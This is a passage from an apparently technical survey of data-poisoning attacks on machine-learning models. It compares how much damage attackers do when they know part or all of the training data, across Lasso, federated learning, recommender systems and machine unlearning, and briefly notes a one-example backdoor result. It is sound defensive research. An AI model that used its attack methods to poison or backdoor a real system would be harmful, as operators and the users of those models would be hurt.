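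The line is also easy to learn well enough, since a thousand labelled points usually fix it to within a few tenths of a degree, whether they come from the training set or from other data from the same source. In this task, an attacker who had seen 2% of the 50,000 points could do most of the damage that full knowledge allows, and so could an attacker at p = 0 with a thousand similar points. The proof therefore measures how much less damage an attacker can do without knowing the rule that generates the labels, while the Lasso theorem measures the effect of not knowing which sample the challenger drew.

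### Deleting examples blindly

In the deletion version of the game, the attacker removes εn training points instead of adding any. A data-aware attacker deletes all the points in a narrow wedge next to the true line. The learner then cannot tell where in the wedge the line belongs, so its error is again of order ε.

A data-oblivious attacker has to choose which positions to delete, such as rows 17 and 4,032, without knowing what they contain. The challenger drew all the rows independently from the same distribution, so the remaining (1 − ε)n rows are still an ordinary random sample, only slightly smaller than the original n. In the 50,000-point example, deleting 1% this way leaves 49,500 points, and the learner does almost exactly as well as before.

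The paper is inconsistent about the size of the remaining error. The theorem gives a limit that shrinks exponentially as n grows, but the proof sketch gives a rate of about 1/((1 − ε)n). The slower rate is the one to use, because with n points spread around the origin, the nearest ones typically leave a gap around the true line of about 1/n of the full range of directions. The learner cannot tell where in that gap the line lies, so the error cannot be exponentially small. Even at the slower rate, the error from blind deletion vanishes as the dataset grows, while the error from data-aware deletion stays at order ε.

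This result depends on what a blind attacker is allowed to delete. In the model used by *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023), a blind attacker can likewise only remove good examples at random. The paper mentions an alternative in which the attacker removes part of the distribution, such as every point in a certain region. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) defines blind deletion this way. Under that definition, an attacker who knew the true line could have the whole wedge deleted without seeing any points, and would do damage of order ε.

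In a shared pool of photographs, an outsider who somehow triggered the deletion of arbitrary files would be deleting at random. An organiser who persuaded every contributor of owl photographs to withdraw them would be deleting by description, and wouldn't need to have seen any of the photographs. The theorem also doesn't cover contributors who withdraw images they prepared themselves, since they know exactly what they are deleting. It doesn't cover approximate unlearning either, because the learner in the proof trains from scratch on whatever remains.

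### How far the proofs reach

Deng and colleagues' Lasso theorem shows that reading the data is decisive for some choice of dataset size, number of features and spread. They chose these values to produce a gap between attackers who read the data and those who don't. The theorem doesn't show that the gap is large for a given real dataset, or that it exists at all for a neural network.

The proof also depends on the game limiting the sum of the absolute values in each poison row, so that a row pushing one feature as hard as the limit allows can't push any others. The paper's formal definitions of instability and resilience limit only the largest of these values, which would be too weak for the proof. A blind attacker could then set every feature in a row to 1 and push them all at once, without having to choose among them.

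A gap due to chance patterns in the sample should also shrink as the sample grows. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied attacks that aim to raise a linear classifier's overall error. They proved that, under regularity conditions, the damage from the best possible attack on the actual training set converges to the damage from the best attack on the distribution. These conditions hold for most properly regularised convex problems. With enough data, an attacker who knows the distribution should therefore gain little from seeing the training set. Deng and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, has more than 1,600 features for every row, which allows many chance patterns.

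Statisticians have studied the same question for other tasks, usually by asking how much data a method needs to succeed despite an attacker. Canonne and colleagues found that the answer can differ even between two closely related tasks. Seeing the data doesn't help an attacker against mean estimation, which means locating the centre of a Gaussian distribution in many dimensions. It does help against mean testing, which means only deciding whether the centre is at zero or at least a certain distance away. When the number of dimensions is very large, the tester needs roughly 1/ε times as much data against an attacker who has seen the data as against one who hasn't, where ε is the share of corrupted examples. At ε = 0.01, that is about 100 times as much. The difference remains if the attacker can only add examples. It probably disappears if the tester has to run in a reasonable time, because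 they give strong evidence that efficient methods need the larger amount of data against either attacker.

*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026), by Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, studies a learner that has to decide which of two known distributions produced its data. It shows that seeing the data first helps the attacker no more than a slightly larger budget would, for instance 1.01ε instead of ε. But a slightly larger budget can sometimes greatly increase the amount of data the learner needs, so the learner may still need considerably more data against an attacker who sees the data than against one who doesn't, even if both have exactly the same budget.

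The broadest result appears to contradict Deng and colleagues. In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) conjectured that attackers who have seen the data are never much stronger than those who haven't, and proved it for added examples and for one broad class of algorithms. Blanc and Valiant then proved it for every type of corruption in their framework, including deletion, and for attackers with partial knowledge of the sample. Their proof, however, allows the learner to change its method by collecting a much larger dataset and training on a random subsample. An attacker who has read the whole dataset therefore still doesn't know which examples the learner will use.

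The simplified Lasso model shows why subsampling works. If the learner trains on one row in every 100, a feature's score in the full dataset has a correlation of only 0.1 with its score in the subsample. The best of the 500,000 features would then have an expected training score of about 0.5 standard deviations instead of 4.7, so an attacker who knows the full dataset would do little better than one who has seen none of it.

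Blanc and Valiant's general guarantee requires a dataset that grows with the fourth power of the subsample size, so training on 1,000 examples requires a dataset on the order of a trillion. They also show that some polynomial increase is unavoidable. Their result is compatible with that of Deng and colleagues, who keep the dataset and the learner fixed. Blanc and Valiant's theorem doesn't protect an operator who trains on the whole pool.

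In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025), Lechner, Bie and Kamath constructed a set of distributions that a learner can identify when an attacker adds examples without seeing the sample, but not when the attacker has seen it, however much data the learner collects. Blanc and Valiant's guarantee doesn't apply because the amount of data it requires depends on the number of possible examples, which is unlimited in this construction. Lechner and colleagues call the problem somewhat contrived.

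An attacker can achieve some goals without looking for a weak point in the data. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poison example can plant a backdoor even if the attacker has seen no training data and knows only general facts, such as the size of the dataset, the largest possible input and the training settings.

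## Poisoning results at different known fractions

In their Gaussian simulation with 300 rows and 500,000 features, Deng and colleagues tested values of p from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%. The attacker targeted the feature closest to being selected in the rows it could see. Deng and colleagues averaged the number of poison rows needed over 30 random choices of the visible rows.

The blind attacker needed far more poison rows than the fully informed one, and the number fell gradually as the attacker knew more of the data. The results appear only as a curve, so a reader can only estimate R(p) by eye. The poison budgets are large whatever the exact values, since a feature with a score of zero would take about 125 poison rows, compared with 300 genuine rows.

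### Noisy genes and clear digits

Deng and colleagues repeated the test on real data, including two datasets that record gene activity. SMK has 187 smokers and 19,993 genes, and TOX has 171 patients and 5,748 genes. Both behaved much like the artificial data. Even an attacker who had seen half of the patients could not identify the most vulnerable gene, which they attribute to noise. They also report that an attacker who knew 20% of a dataset sometimes did little better than one who knew nothing. The simplified model in the previous section predicts that this attacker would achieve 45% of the possible reduction in poison rows, so it overestimates the benefit of partial knowledge for some real data. One likely reason is that 20% of TOX is only 34 patients, too few to estimate the residuals well.

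On MNIST, where each feature is a pixel of a handwritten digit, the number of poison rows fell faster as the known fraction p grew. Deng and colleagues attribute this to MNIST's cleaner data. The amount of data probably matters too. The MNIST training set has 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, so even 5% of it would be 3,000 images, or several per pixel, while half of TOX is about 85 patients for 5,748 genes.

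The quick fall on MNIST may also have little to do with seeing the training set itself. If a pixel is vulnerable because of how people write digits, an attacker could also find it by studying other digits from the same source, but the experiment's attacker at p = 0 has no such digits.

For classification, Deng and colleagues compared only attackers who knew all of the training data with attackers who knew none of it. With 1,000 training points, the fully informed attacker's damage grew in proportion to the poisoning budget for budgets up to 20%, while three blind strategies had no consistent effect.

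Each of these counts is the number of poison rows that turned out to be enough for the full dataset, but a real attacker who has seen half of it doesn't know that number and has to guess when to stop.

### Success on the attacker's model and on the victim's

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, measured how far off such guesses can be. Their attack, StingRay, tries to make a classifier mislabel one chosen target, for example by labeling a malicious Android app as harmless. The attacker starts with genuine examples that resemble the target but already have the desired label, and changes each one slightly to resemble the target more. The changes are small enough that whoever labels the data should still give the examples that label. The attacker keeps adding them until a stand-in model, trained on whatever data the attacker has, mislabels the target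 or the budget runs out.

Suciu and colleagues report three success rates. Perceived success is the share of targets that the attacker's stand-in model mislabels. Actual success is the share that the victim's model mislabels when the attacker releases only the attacks that worked on the stand-in. Potential success is the share that the victim's model would mislabel if the attacker released every attack, including those that failed on the stand-in.

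The experiments included attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images, with up to 64 poison images each. They also included 1,717 attacks on Drebin, an Android malware detector, with up to 425 poison apps each, or 0.5% of the training set.

| Data the attacker had | Perceived success | Actual success | Potential success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Images:** 35,000 of the 50,000 training images | 73% | 68% | 76% |
| All 50,000 | 78% | 70% | 74% |
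| 80% of the training set plus other images from the same source, 45,000 in total | 82% | 69% | 74% |
| The same 80% plus more other images, 50,000 in total | 70% | 62% | 68% |
| **Malware:** 8,514 of the 85,148 training apps | 69% | 27% | 27% |
| All 85,148 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8,514 other apps from the same source | 53% | 21% | 24% |
| 43,865 other apps from the same source | 36% | 29% | 39% |

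For images, knowing 70% of the training set was about as useful as knowing all of it. The success rates of 68% and 70% differ by only two targets out of 100, well within the noise. Even with full knowledge, perceived and actual success differed by eight points, because the software processed the examples in a different order each time. Suciu and colleagues suggest that the lower figure of 62% arose because the attacker more often built poison from images missing from the victim's training set, so the poison had no genuine neighbours to reinforce it. That is plausible, but a seven-point difference on 100 targets is weak evidence for it.

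The image experiment also gives the attacker more influence than 64 poisoned images in 50,000 would usually have, because the victim first trains on clean data and then updates the network on a few small batches that contain the poison. Every attacker in the experiment knew at least 70% of the images, so the results don't show what would happen at p = 0.1.

The malware experiment does include p = 0.1, where the attack's actual success rate fell from 50% to 27%. The attacker would not have noticed the drop, because the attack succeeded 69% of the time on the stand-in model trained on 8,514 apps, more often than with full knowledge. An evaluator who measured success on the attacker's own model would wrongly conclude that knowing less makes the attack stronger.

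The third malware row gives a zero-knowledge baseline with the same amount of data. An attacker with 8,514 apps from the same source, none of them in the training set, succeeded 21% of the time. The recovered share at p = 0.1 is therefore (27 − 21) / (50 − 21), or about 0.21. Of the partly informed attacker's 27% success rate, 21 percentage points came from having realistic apps and only six from having the victim's apps.

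An attacker with 43,865 other apps did about as well as one with 8,514 apps from the real training set. That row needs some caution, because 43,865 separate apps plus 85,148 training apps would exceed the 123,453 in the whole Drebin collection. Either the two sets overlapped or the victim trained on fewer apps in that test.

Hiding the detector's features protected it more than hiding its training apps. The actual success rate was 12% for attackers who knew 60% of the features and 3% for those who knew 20%.

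Suciu and colleagues also tested an evasion attack on MNIST, in which the attacker alters the image to be classified, not the training data. It succeeded 80% of the time for a white-box attacker. For attackers who knew 70% or 80% of the training set and had to train their own model, success on the victim fell to between 18% and 19%, although they perceived success rates of at least 90%. Success fell much more than StingRay's did on images, but this isn't a poisoning result, and the missing data may not be the main cause. The white-box attacker also had the victim's model, and Suciu and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew all the data but had to train a separate model.

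### Participants who see each other's updates

In federated learning, people train a model together without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, every device adjusts it using its own data and returns an update, and the server combines the updates. An attacker who controls several devices knows the data on them and can also send the server any update, without having to find training examples that would produce it.

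Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, simulated 100 devices, 20 of them under the attacker's control. With "partial knowledge", the attacker sees only the data and updates of those 20 devices, so p is about 0.2. With "full knowledge", the attacker sees those of all 100. (In their paper, p instead measures how unevenly the classes are distributed among the devices.) The attacker controls 20 devices in both cases, so any difference in damage comes from what the attacker knows.

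The server combined the updates with rules designed to withstand malicious devices. Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. For each parameter, the trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, while the median takes the middle value. The table shows the error rates on MNIST. Its last column gives the partly informed attacker's damage as a share of the fully informed attacker's.

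| Model and rule | No attack | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge | Share of full damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Krum | 14% | 72% | 80% | 0.88 |
| Logistic regression, trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 52% | 0.28 |
| Logistic regression, median | 13% | 19% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Neural network, Krum | 11% | 75% | 77% | 0.97 |
| Neural network, trimmed mean | 6% | 14% | 23% | 0.47 |
| Neural network, median | 6% | 28% | 32% | 0.85 |

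In nine further tests on three other datasets, the share of the damage was between 0.60 and 1. Knowing a fifth of the data was therefore usually enough to do most of the damage. But for logistic regression on MNIST, changing only the aggregation rule lowered the share from 0.88 to 0.28.

How the attack works explains much of this. The attacker needs to know whether the honest devices are about to raise or lower each parameter, so that it can push the other way. The average update from the attacker's own devices predicts this fairly well, and in one test with the trimmed mean it gave the right direction for 76% of the parameters. A fully informed attacker also knows the most extreme honest value of each parameter and can place malicious values just beyond it. A partly informed attacker has to estimate that value because it can't learn it from its own devices.

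Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, designed stronger attacks and tested them with attackers who could see the honest updates and attackers who couldn't, again with 20% of the participants malicious. Attackers who couldn't see the honest updates used updates computed on the malicious devices' own data. When attackers knew the aggregation rule, those who couldn't see the honest updates did at least 90% as much damage as those who could in 21 of the 35 reported combinations of dataset, model and rule. On CIFAR-10 with the trimmed mean, for example, AlexNet lost 45.0 points of accuracy when the attacker couldn't see the honest updates and 45.8 when the attacker could. Five of the 21 are weak evidence about the effect of knowledge, because one defence failed so badly that both attackers reduced the model to random guessing.

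The largest exception was on FEMNIST, a dataset in which each participant holds their own handwriting. Against Krum, the damage fell from 30.0 points to 2.9 when the attacker could no longer see the honest updates. The malicious participants' handwriting may have been a poor guide to everyone else's. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute the drop to Krum's rule of keeping a single update, which lets an attacker who knows all the others tune a malicious one to be chosen. In Fang and colleagues' tests, by contrast, full knowledge added little against Krum. Their attack stopped at the first malicious update that Krum accepted instead of searching for the most damaging one, so it made less use of the extra information. The damage measured at p = 1 therefore depends on the attack method, and a better method can make knowledge look more valuable.

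Small differences in these results mean little. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr averaged each figure over three training runs, and sometimes the less informed attacker did more damage. In one case on CIFAR-10 the reversal was 3.9 points, which they attribute to randomness in the initial model and in how they divided the data. Another reversal was almost ten points. On a dataset of shopping records, with the trimmed mean, one attack lowered accuracy by 16.9 points when the attacker could see the honest updates and by 26.8 when it couldn't. Either three runs are too few, or that attack doesn't use the extra information well.

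An attacker's capabilities matter at least as much as their knowledge of the data. Fang and colleagues compared their attack with an older one in which the attacker knew the full 6,000-image training set but could only add poisoned examples to the compromised devices. With plain averaging, the older attack raised the error from 10% to 15%. Fang and colleagues' attacker knew only the compromised devices' data but could send arbitrary updates, and raised the error to 54%.

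### When knowledge and control rise together

Fang and colleagues also varied the number of compromised devices. The error usually rose as this number increased, although against Krum it sometimes fell. These results don't show how damage depends on p alone, because each extra compromised device raises both p and the attack budget. Their test with different total numbers of devices has the same problem. The attacker always controlled a fifth of the devices, so doubling the total doubled both the number the attacker saw and the number it controlled.

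Separating the effect of knowledge from the effect of control would require an attacker who can read some honest devices without controlling them. *PoisonedFL* (2024) points out that an attacker can inject fake participants instead of compromising genuine ones. This increases the attacker's control without giving them any genuine data.

Newer papers still describe an attacker's knowledge in a few broad levels, but they define those levels differently. In *XFED* (2026), partial knowledge means access to the malicious participants only, as it did for Fang and colleagues. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) uses the term for an attacker who knows how many honest participants there are but sees none of what they send. Under both definitions, the attacker knows nothing about any honest participant's data, which excludes an attacker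 who has seen, say, a tenth of it.

### Known ratings in recommender systems

Recommender systems suggest films or products based on many users' past choices. An attacker can promote an item by creating fake users whose ratings make the system associate it with things real people like. Knowing the real ratings helps the attacker choose the fake ones.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) tested this on MovieLens-1M, which contains about a million film ratings by 6,040 users. They added 5% fake users and measured the share of real users who then had the promoted film among their top ten recommendations. Without an attack, the average was 0.17%. A fully informed attacker raised it to 0.99%. An attacker who knew a random 30% of the ratings reached 0.92%, and one who knew all the ratings of 30% of the users reached 0.91%.

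At p = 0.3, the attacker therefore did about 90% of the full damage. But adding fake users with randomly chosen films, which takes almost no knowledge, reached 0.69%. Measured from that baseline, the attacker with 30% knowledge achieved (0.92 − 0.69) / (0.99 − 0.69), or about 77%, of the gain from full knowledge. With full knowledge, the attack put the film in front of only about 60 of the 6,040 users, compared with about 56 at 30% knowledge. These figures are averages over only five promoted films.

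The results here were almost the same whether the attacker knew scattered ratings or some users' complete histories. This mildly supports using a random sample to model collusion, at least for large datasets in which no small group has unusual tastes.

Two older attacks depended much more on the data. One of them, the bandwagon attack, has fake users rate a few popular films. It reached 0.80% with full knowledge of the ratings but only 0.60% with 30% of them, which was less than choosing films at random achieved.

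In *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020), the attack also improved as the attacker observed more ratings. The attacker first saw the users who had rated the promoted item, then the other items those users had rated, and so on, rather than a random sample of ratings. Ratings near the promoted item are probably the most useful, so knowing a small fraction p chosen this way may help the attacker more than knowing the same fraction chosen at random. An attacker who can look up an item's reviewers on a public website might well have this kind of knowledge.

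The assumption that an attacker knows a large share of all ratings is harder to justify. *Spattack* (2025) criticises earlier attacks for assuming access to all or a substantial part of the interaction history, when real systems often keep that data private or spread across devices.

### How to read a damage curve

*FedRecAttack* (2022) reports results for several small known fractions in an attack on a federated recommender. In this kind of system, the server shares what it has learned about the items, but information about each user's tastes stays on that user's device. The attacker knows a small public share of the interactions, such as published reviews, and uses them to estimate users' tastes. The main test used 100,000 film ratings from 943 users, and malicious users made up 5% of all users. "Exposure" is roughly the share of users who see the films the attacker is promoting among their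 top five recommendations.

| Known share of interactions | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 94.0% |
| 2% | 98.2% |
| 3% | 98.8% |
| 5% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 99.1% |

The curve starts at zero because FedRecAttack cannot estimate users' tastes without data. A sensible attacker at p = 0 would use another method, so measuring the rise from zero can overstate the value of knowing part of the data. On a dataset of computer games, also with 5% malicious users, FedRecAttack went from 0% to 98% exposure when the attacker learned 1% of the interactions. An attack that only needed to know which games were popular reached 72%, so the known interactions added 27 points over that baseline, not 98. On the film data used in the table, the same popularity attack reached only 0.1%, so almost all of the rise there is a gain from the known interactions.

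The extra knowledge may also make an attack harder to notice. On a larger film dataset with 10% malicious users, an earlier attack, PipAttack, which also relies on popularity, achieved 95% exposure, against 97% for FedRecAttack. But PipAttack cut the system's recommendation accuracy from 0.594 to 0.438, which an operator would probably notice, while FedRecAttack cut it only to 0.590.

Nearly all of the rise happens between 0% and 1%, with no measurements in between. In this dataset, 1% is about 1,000 interactions, or roughly one film per user. Knowing a tenth of that might be enough to produce the rise, or might achieve nothing, and a straight line between the two points would obscure this uncertainty. An evaluator who finds such a jump should test more values of p within it. Whether a stronger attack makes the curve rise or fall depends on the vertical axis. Deng and colleagues plot the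 number of poison rows needed, so a falling curve means a stronger attack.

Knowing more than 2% of the interactions seems to add almost nothing, partly because exposure cannot go above 100%. Nobody measured the damage at p = 1, but this ceiling means that the recovered share with 1% known is at least 0.94 for this method. Further knowledge might still help a weaker attacker. With 1% of the interactions known, exposure was 0.4% when 2% of the users were malicious, 69% when 3% were, and 94% when 5% were. A test with 3% malicious users would have left room for extra knowledge to show an effect. In general, it is best to vary p at a budget where even a fully informed attacker succeeds only some of the time.

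Exposure fell from 99.4% to 99.1% as the known share rose from 5% to 10%. This is most likely noise, but readers can't check without repeated runs. Results vary between training runs even when the attacker knows the whole dataset (p = 1), as StingRay's eight-point gap showed. They also vary with which examples the attacker happens to see, except at p = 1, where there is only one possible subset. Measuring both kinds of variation takes several random subsets at each p and several training runs for each subset.

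A precise average over many subsets can still be a poor guide to how many poison rows a particular attacker needs. In the simplified Lasso model from the previous section, an attacker who has seen 20% of the rows needs 83 poison rows on average, with a standard deviation of about 15 across subsets. Averaging over 30 subsets, as Deng and colleagues did, would estimate the mean to within about three rows. But a real attacker has only one subset, and about one in six attackers would need 68 rows or fewer. An operator deciding how many poison rows the system must withstand should therefore consider the subsets that require the fewest, as well as the mean.

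## Unlearning attacks by users who know 1 to 10 percent of the data

In the "unlearning usability attack", which Ma and colleagues described in July 2024, the attacker contributes data that is good for the model, then asks for it to be unlearned after training. The attacks in the previous section all put something harmful into the training process, but this one does its damage when the data is removed. The unlearning method removes much more than the model learned from the attacker's few images, so the model also gets worse at recognising everybody else's images.

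Ma and colleagues tested attackers who knew between 1% and 10% of the training set and attackers who knew all of it. Their CIFAR-10 test at p = 0.1 has the same proportions as the running example.

### The conditions of the test

In some earlier attacks, the user asks the server to forget an altered version of an image they contributed. A server can block these attacks by storing a hash of every file (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes) and rejecting requests that don't match. Liu and colleagues list such membership checks among the defences for unlearning systems. Ma and colleagues' attack passes this check because the attacker asks the server to forget exactly the files that the attacker uploaded.

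The attacker also prepares the images without access to the classifier, even to query it, and without knowing its architecture or the unlearning method. In the main experiments, the attacker prepared them with a small convolutional network, while the victim trained a larger one, ResNet18.

Another condition is that the server may not repair the model after a deletion by training it further on other users' data. Ma and colleagues argue that reusing everyone's data for each deletion request would raise privacy concerns and make it easier to overload the service with requests. Many unlearning methods include such a repair step, however, and the attack would probably be weaker against them.

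In the tests where the attacker knows all the training data (p = 1), the attacker gets it from a dishonest developer. In the tests where the attacker knows only part of the data, it comes from colluding users. Both kinds of test used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### Condensing a dataset into a hundred images

Ma and colleagues call the attacker's images "informative benign data". They make them with a technique from dataset condensation, which tries to replace a large training set with a few synthetic images that teach a model nearly as much. Zhao and Bilen (2023), in *Dataset Condensation with Distribution Matching*, proposed doing this by giving the synthetic images the same features as the real ones, as measured by many different networks. Written out in words, the attacker's problem is:

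choose M to minimise the average, over random θ, of ‖(average of φ_θ(x) over the images x in T) − (average of φ_θ(m) over the images m in M)‖².

T is the set of images the attacker knows, and M is the set of synthetic images the attacker will contribute. φ_θ is a neural network that turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, its features. θ is the network's parameters, which the attacker draws at random and never trains. The squared double bars denote the squared distance between the two lists of averages.

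The attacker starts with some synthetic images for each category, draws a random network, and uses it to compute the average features of the real and synthetic images. They then change the synthetic images' pixels slightly to bring the two averages closer together. *Bilateral Distribution Compression* (2025) explains that the procedure repeats with new random networks so that the images can't just match the quirks of one network. *Dataset Condensation for Time Series Classification via Dual Domain Matching* (2024) reports that each step usually compares a batch of synthetic examples with a batch of real ones, rather than with the whole dataset. Ma and colleagues also apply random rotations and crops to both sets of images so that the averages still match after small changes in position.

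Matching averages of raw pixels would produce a blurred picture of a typical cat. The networks' features are more complicated functions of the pixels, such as whether there is an edge in a certain place, so their averages hold more information about the category. But the method still matches only averages. *M3D* (2023) describes itself as the first condensation method of this family to also match higher-order moments, such as how much the features vary. *Improved Distribution Matching for Dataset Condensation* (2023) also points out that nobody had verified that random networks are a valid way to measure the match.

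A model does learn a lot from the condensed images. Ma and colleagues trained networks on only one image per category. Accuracy was about 49% on MNIST and 13% on CIFAR-10 with randomly chosen real images, and about 86% and 28% with condensed images.

For the attacks with colluders, Ma and colleagues made 100 images for each dataset, or about 0.2% of the training set. They made ten for each category of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and one for each of CIFAR-100's 100 categories. Adding these images did not visibly harm the model.

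The attacker's objective doesn't include the victim's model, the unlearning method or the accuracy after deletion. It produces images that are useful for training, and the attacker relies on their deletion also harming the model. A method that optimized directly for this harm might do more damage with the same knowledge, including at p = 1.

### Four ways to forget an image

Ma and colleagues tested four approximate unlearning methods. One of them, the negative gradient method described in the first section, moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises the error on the deleted images.

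The first-order method makes a slightly altered copy of each deleted image and adjusts the model as if the developer had trained on the copies instead:

new parameters = old parameters − τ × (sum of error gradients on the copies − sum of error gradients on the originals),

where τ is the step size. The second-order method uses the same difference but replaces τ with the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that records how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. It therefore takes longer steps in directions where the error changes slowly and shorter ones where it changes fast.

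Amnesiac unlearning, as Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh describe it, requires the developer to store the parameter changes from each batch of images during training. To delete data, the developer subtracts the changes from the batches that contained it. This doesn't recreate the model that training without those batches would have produced, because every later update depended on the parameters that earlier updates had produced.

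To measure over-unlearning, Ma and colleagues also made each method forget the same number of ordinary images. On CIFAR-10 with p = 0.1, for example, the negative gradient method left the model with 88.7% accuracy after an ordinary deletion and 70.8% after the attacker's, so the damage was 17.9 percentage points.

They first tuned each method on ordinary data to forget as thoroughly as possible without reducing accuracy much, then used the same settings for the attacker's images. A real operator would plausibly do the same, since most requests are ordinary. But this biases the comparison in favor of ordinary data, because the settings were chosen to work well on it.

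Ma and colleagues suggest that the attack works because the condensed images lie near the centre of each category, so forgetting them removes something that many ordinary images share. When the attacker knew all the data, the negative gradient method also lowered accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images by 21 points more than an ordinary deletion did. The attacker's images were only 0.2% of that set, so nearly all of this extra loss was on images that weren't deleted.

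A simpler possible explanation is that condensed images produce larger gradients than ordinary ones, so a step size tuned on ordinary images moves the model too far. If so, capping the size of each update might prevent much of the damage. Ma and colleagues' measurements don't distinguish between the two explanations, and both could be true.

### Full and partial knowledge compared

The table shows the damage on CIFAR-10 in percentage points, with the share of the full-knowledge damage in brackets.

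| Unlearning method | p = 0.02 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative gradient | 11.4 (58%) | 14.0 (72%) | 17.9 (91%) | 19.6 |
| First-order | 14.1 (64%) | 19.4 (89%) | 20.6 (94%) | 21.9 |
| Second-order | 12.3 (38%) | 17.0 (53%) | 25.2 (78%) | 32.1 |
| Amnesiac | 76.6 (101%) | 74.1 (98%) | 76.0 (100%) | 75.8 |

If an operator tested the negative gradient method against a fully informed attacker, the loss would be 19.6 points. The attacker in the running example, who knows a tenth of the images, would cause a loss of 17.9 points, so the test would overstate the damage by less than two points. With the second-order method, the test would overstate it by about seven points.

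The results for the other datasets are rougher, and this table shows them only as shares of the full-knowledge damage. The smallest fraction of the data that the attacker knows is 1% for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 2% for CIFAR-100.

| Dataset and method | Lowest p | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, negative gradient | 63% | 70% | 88% |
| MNIST, first-order | 36% | 58% | 63% |
| MNIST, second-order | 31% | 64% | 93% |
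| MNIST, amnesiac | 56% | 83% | 95% |
| Fashion-MNIST, negative gradient | 26% | 69% | 88% |
| Fashion-MNIST, first-order | 52% | 45% | 56% |
| Fashion-MNIST, second-order | 72% | 46% | 91% |
| Fashion-MNIST, amnesiac | 47% | 95% | 94% |
| CIFAR-100, negative gradient | 76% | 85% | 92% |
| CIFAR-100, first-order | 41% | 55% | 86% |
| CIFAR-100, second-order | 65% | 71% | 85% |
| CIFAR-100, amnesiac | 93% | 102% | 100% |

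Ma and colleagues conclude that an attacker who knows 10% of the data (p = 0.1) can achieve a similar effect to one who colludes with the developer. This holds for most combinations of unlearning method and dataset. Excluding amnesiac unlearning, the attacker who knows 10% does a median of 88% of the colluding attacker's damage. But against the first-order method, the figure was only 63% on MNIST and 56% on Fashion-MNIST, and knowing the other 90% of the data would have added more than 12 points of damage in both cases.

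Attackers did substantial harm even when they knew little of the data. The smallest loss in any of the partial-knowledge tests was 11.1 points, on CIFAR-100 with 2% of the data and the first-order method. Attackers can also compensate for knowing less by contributing more images. When Ma and colleagues kept the known fraction at its lowest setting and raised the attacker's contribution to as much as about 1% of the training set, the loss after deletion grew. An operator can therefore limit the damage by capping the number of images per account, even if the attacker's knowledge stays the same.

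Some operators might run the unlearning method several times to be sure that the data is gone, which makes them more vulnerable to attack. In Ma and colleagues' tests, repeatedly unlearning ordinary images typically reduced accuracy by less than 10%, while repeatedly unlearning condensed images reduced it by more than 40%.

### Why a small sample goes a long way

The real images enter the attacker's objective only through their average features, and averages are easy to estimate. The following calculation, which is not in Ma and colleagues' paper, shows how easy. Suppose a category has n images and the attacker sees a random fraction p of them. For any one feature, the expected squared error of the attacker's average is

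(1 − p) / (pn) × (variance of that feature within the category).

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per category and CIFAR-100 has 500, so the errors are:

| p | CIFAR-10: images known per category | Squared error, as a share of the variance | CIFAR-100: images known per category | Squared error, as a share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100 | 0.0098 | 10 | 0.098 |
| 0.05 | 250 | 0.0038 | 25 | 0.038 |
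| 0.1 | 500 | 0.0018 | 50 | 0.018 |

The average features of ten random cat photographs have a squared error of about 0.1 times the variance. Ten synthetic images that exactly match the average of 100 known cats have an error of about 0.01 times the variance. Someone who knows 2% of CIFAR-10, which includes about 100 cats, can therefore make ten images with about 90% less error than ten random photographs. Someone who knows 10% can reduce the error by about 98%.

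An attacker who uses only averages doesn't need images from the training set itself. If the 100 cats came from the same source but not from the pool, the squared error would rise only slightly, from 0.0098 to 0.0102 (1/100 + 1/5,000) times the variance.

The calculation explains why attackers still do substantial damage at small p, but it predicts a smaller drop than Ma and colleagues measured. If only the error in the averages mattered, an attacker with 2% of CIFAR-10 should do nearly the full damage, but attackers did between 38% and 64% of it against unlearning methods other than amnesiac unlearning. One possible reason is that some important differences between categories are small. If cats and dogs differ by only a tenth of a standard deviation in some feature, an attacker can't reliably tell which has more of it from averages whose typical error is just as large. At p = 0.1 the typical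 error is about 0.04 standard deviations, which makes the comparison much more reliable.

Another possibility is overfitting. Ten small colour images contain 30,720 adjustable pixel values, enough to reproduce peculiarities of the 100 known cats.

CIFAR-100 fits this explanation less well. Its averages have ten times the squared error of CIFAR-10's at the same p, yet an attacker who knew 2% of the data achieved a larger share of the full damage on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, with both the negative gradient and the second-order methods. Perhaps a single synthetic image per category is too crude to benefit much from a more accurate average. Whatever the reason, sampling error alone can't predict the share of damage on a new dataset.

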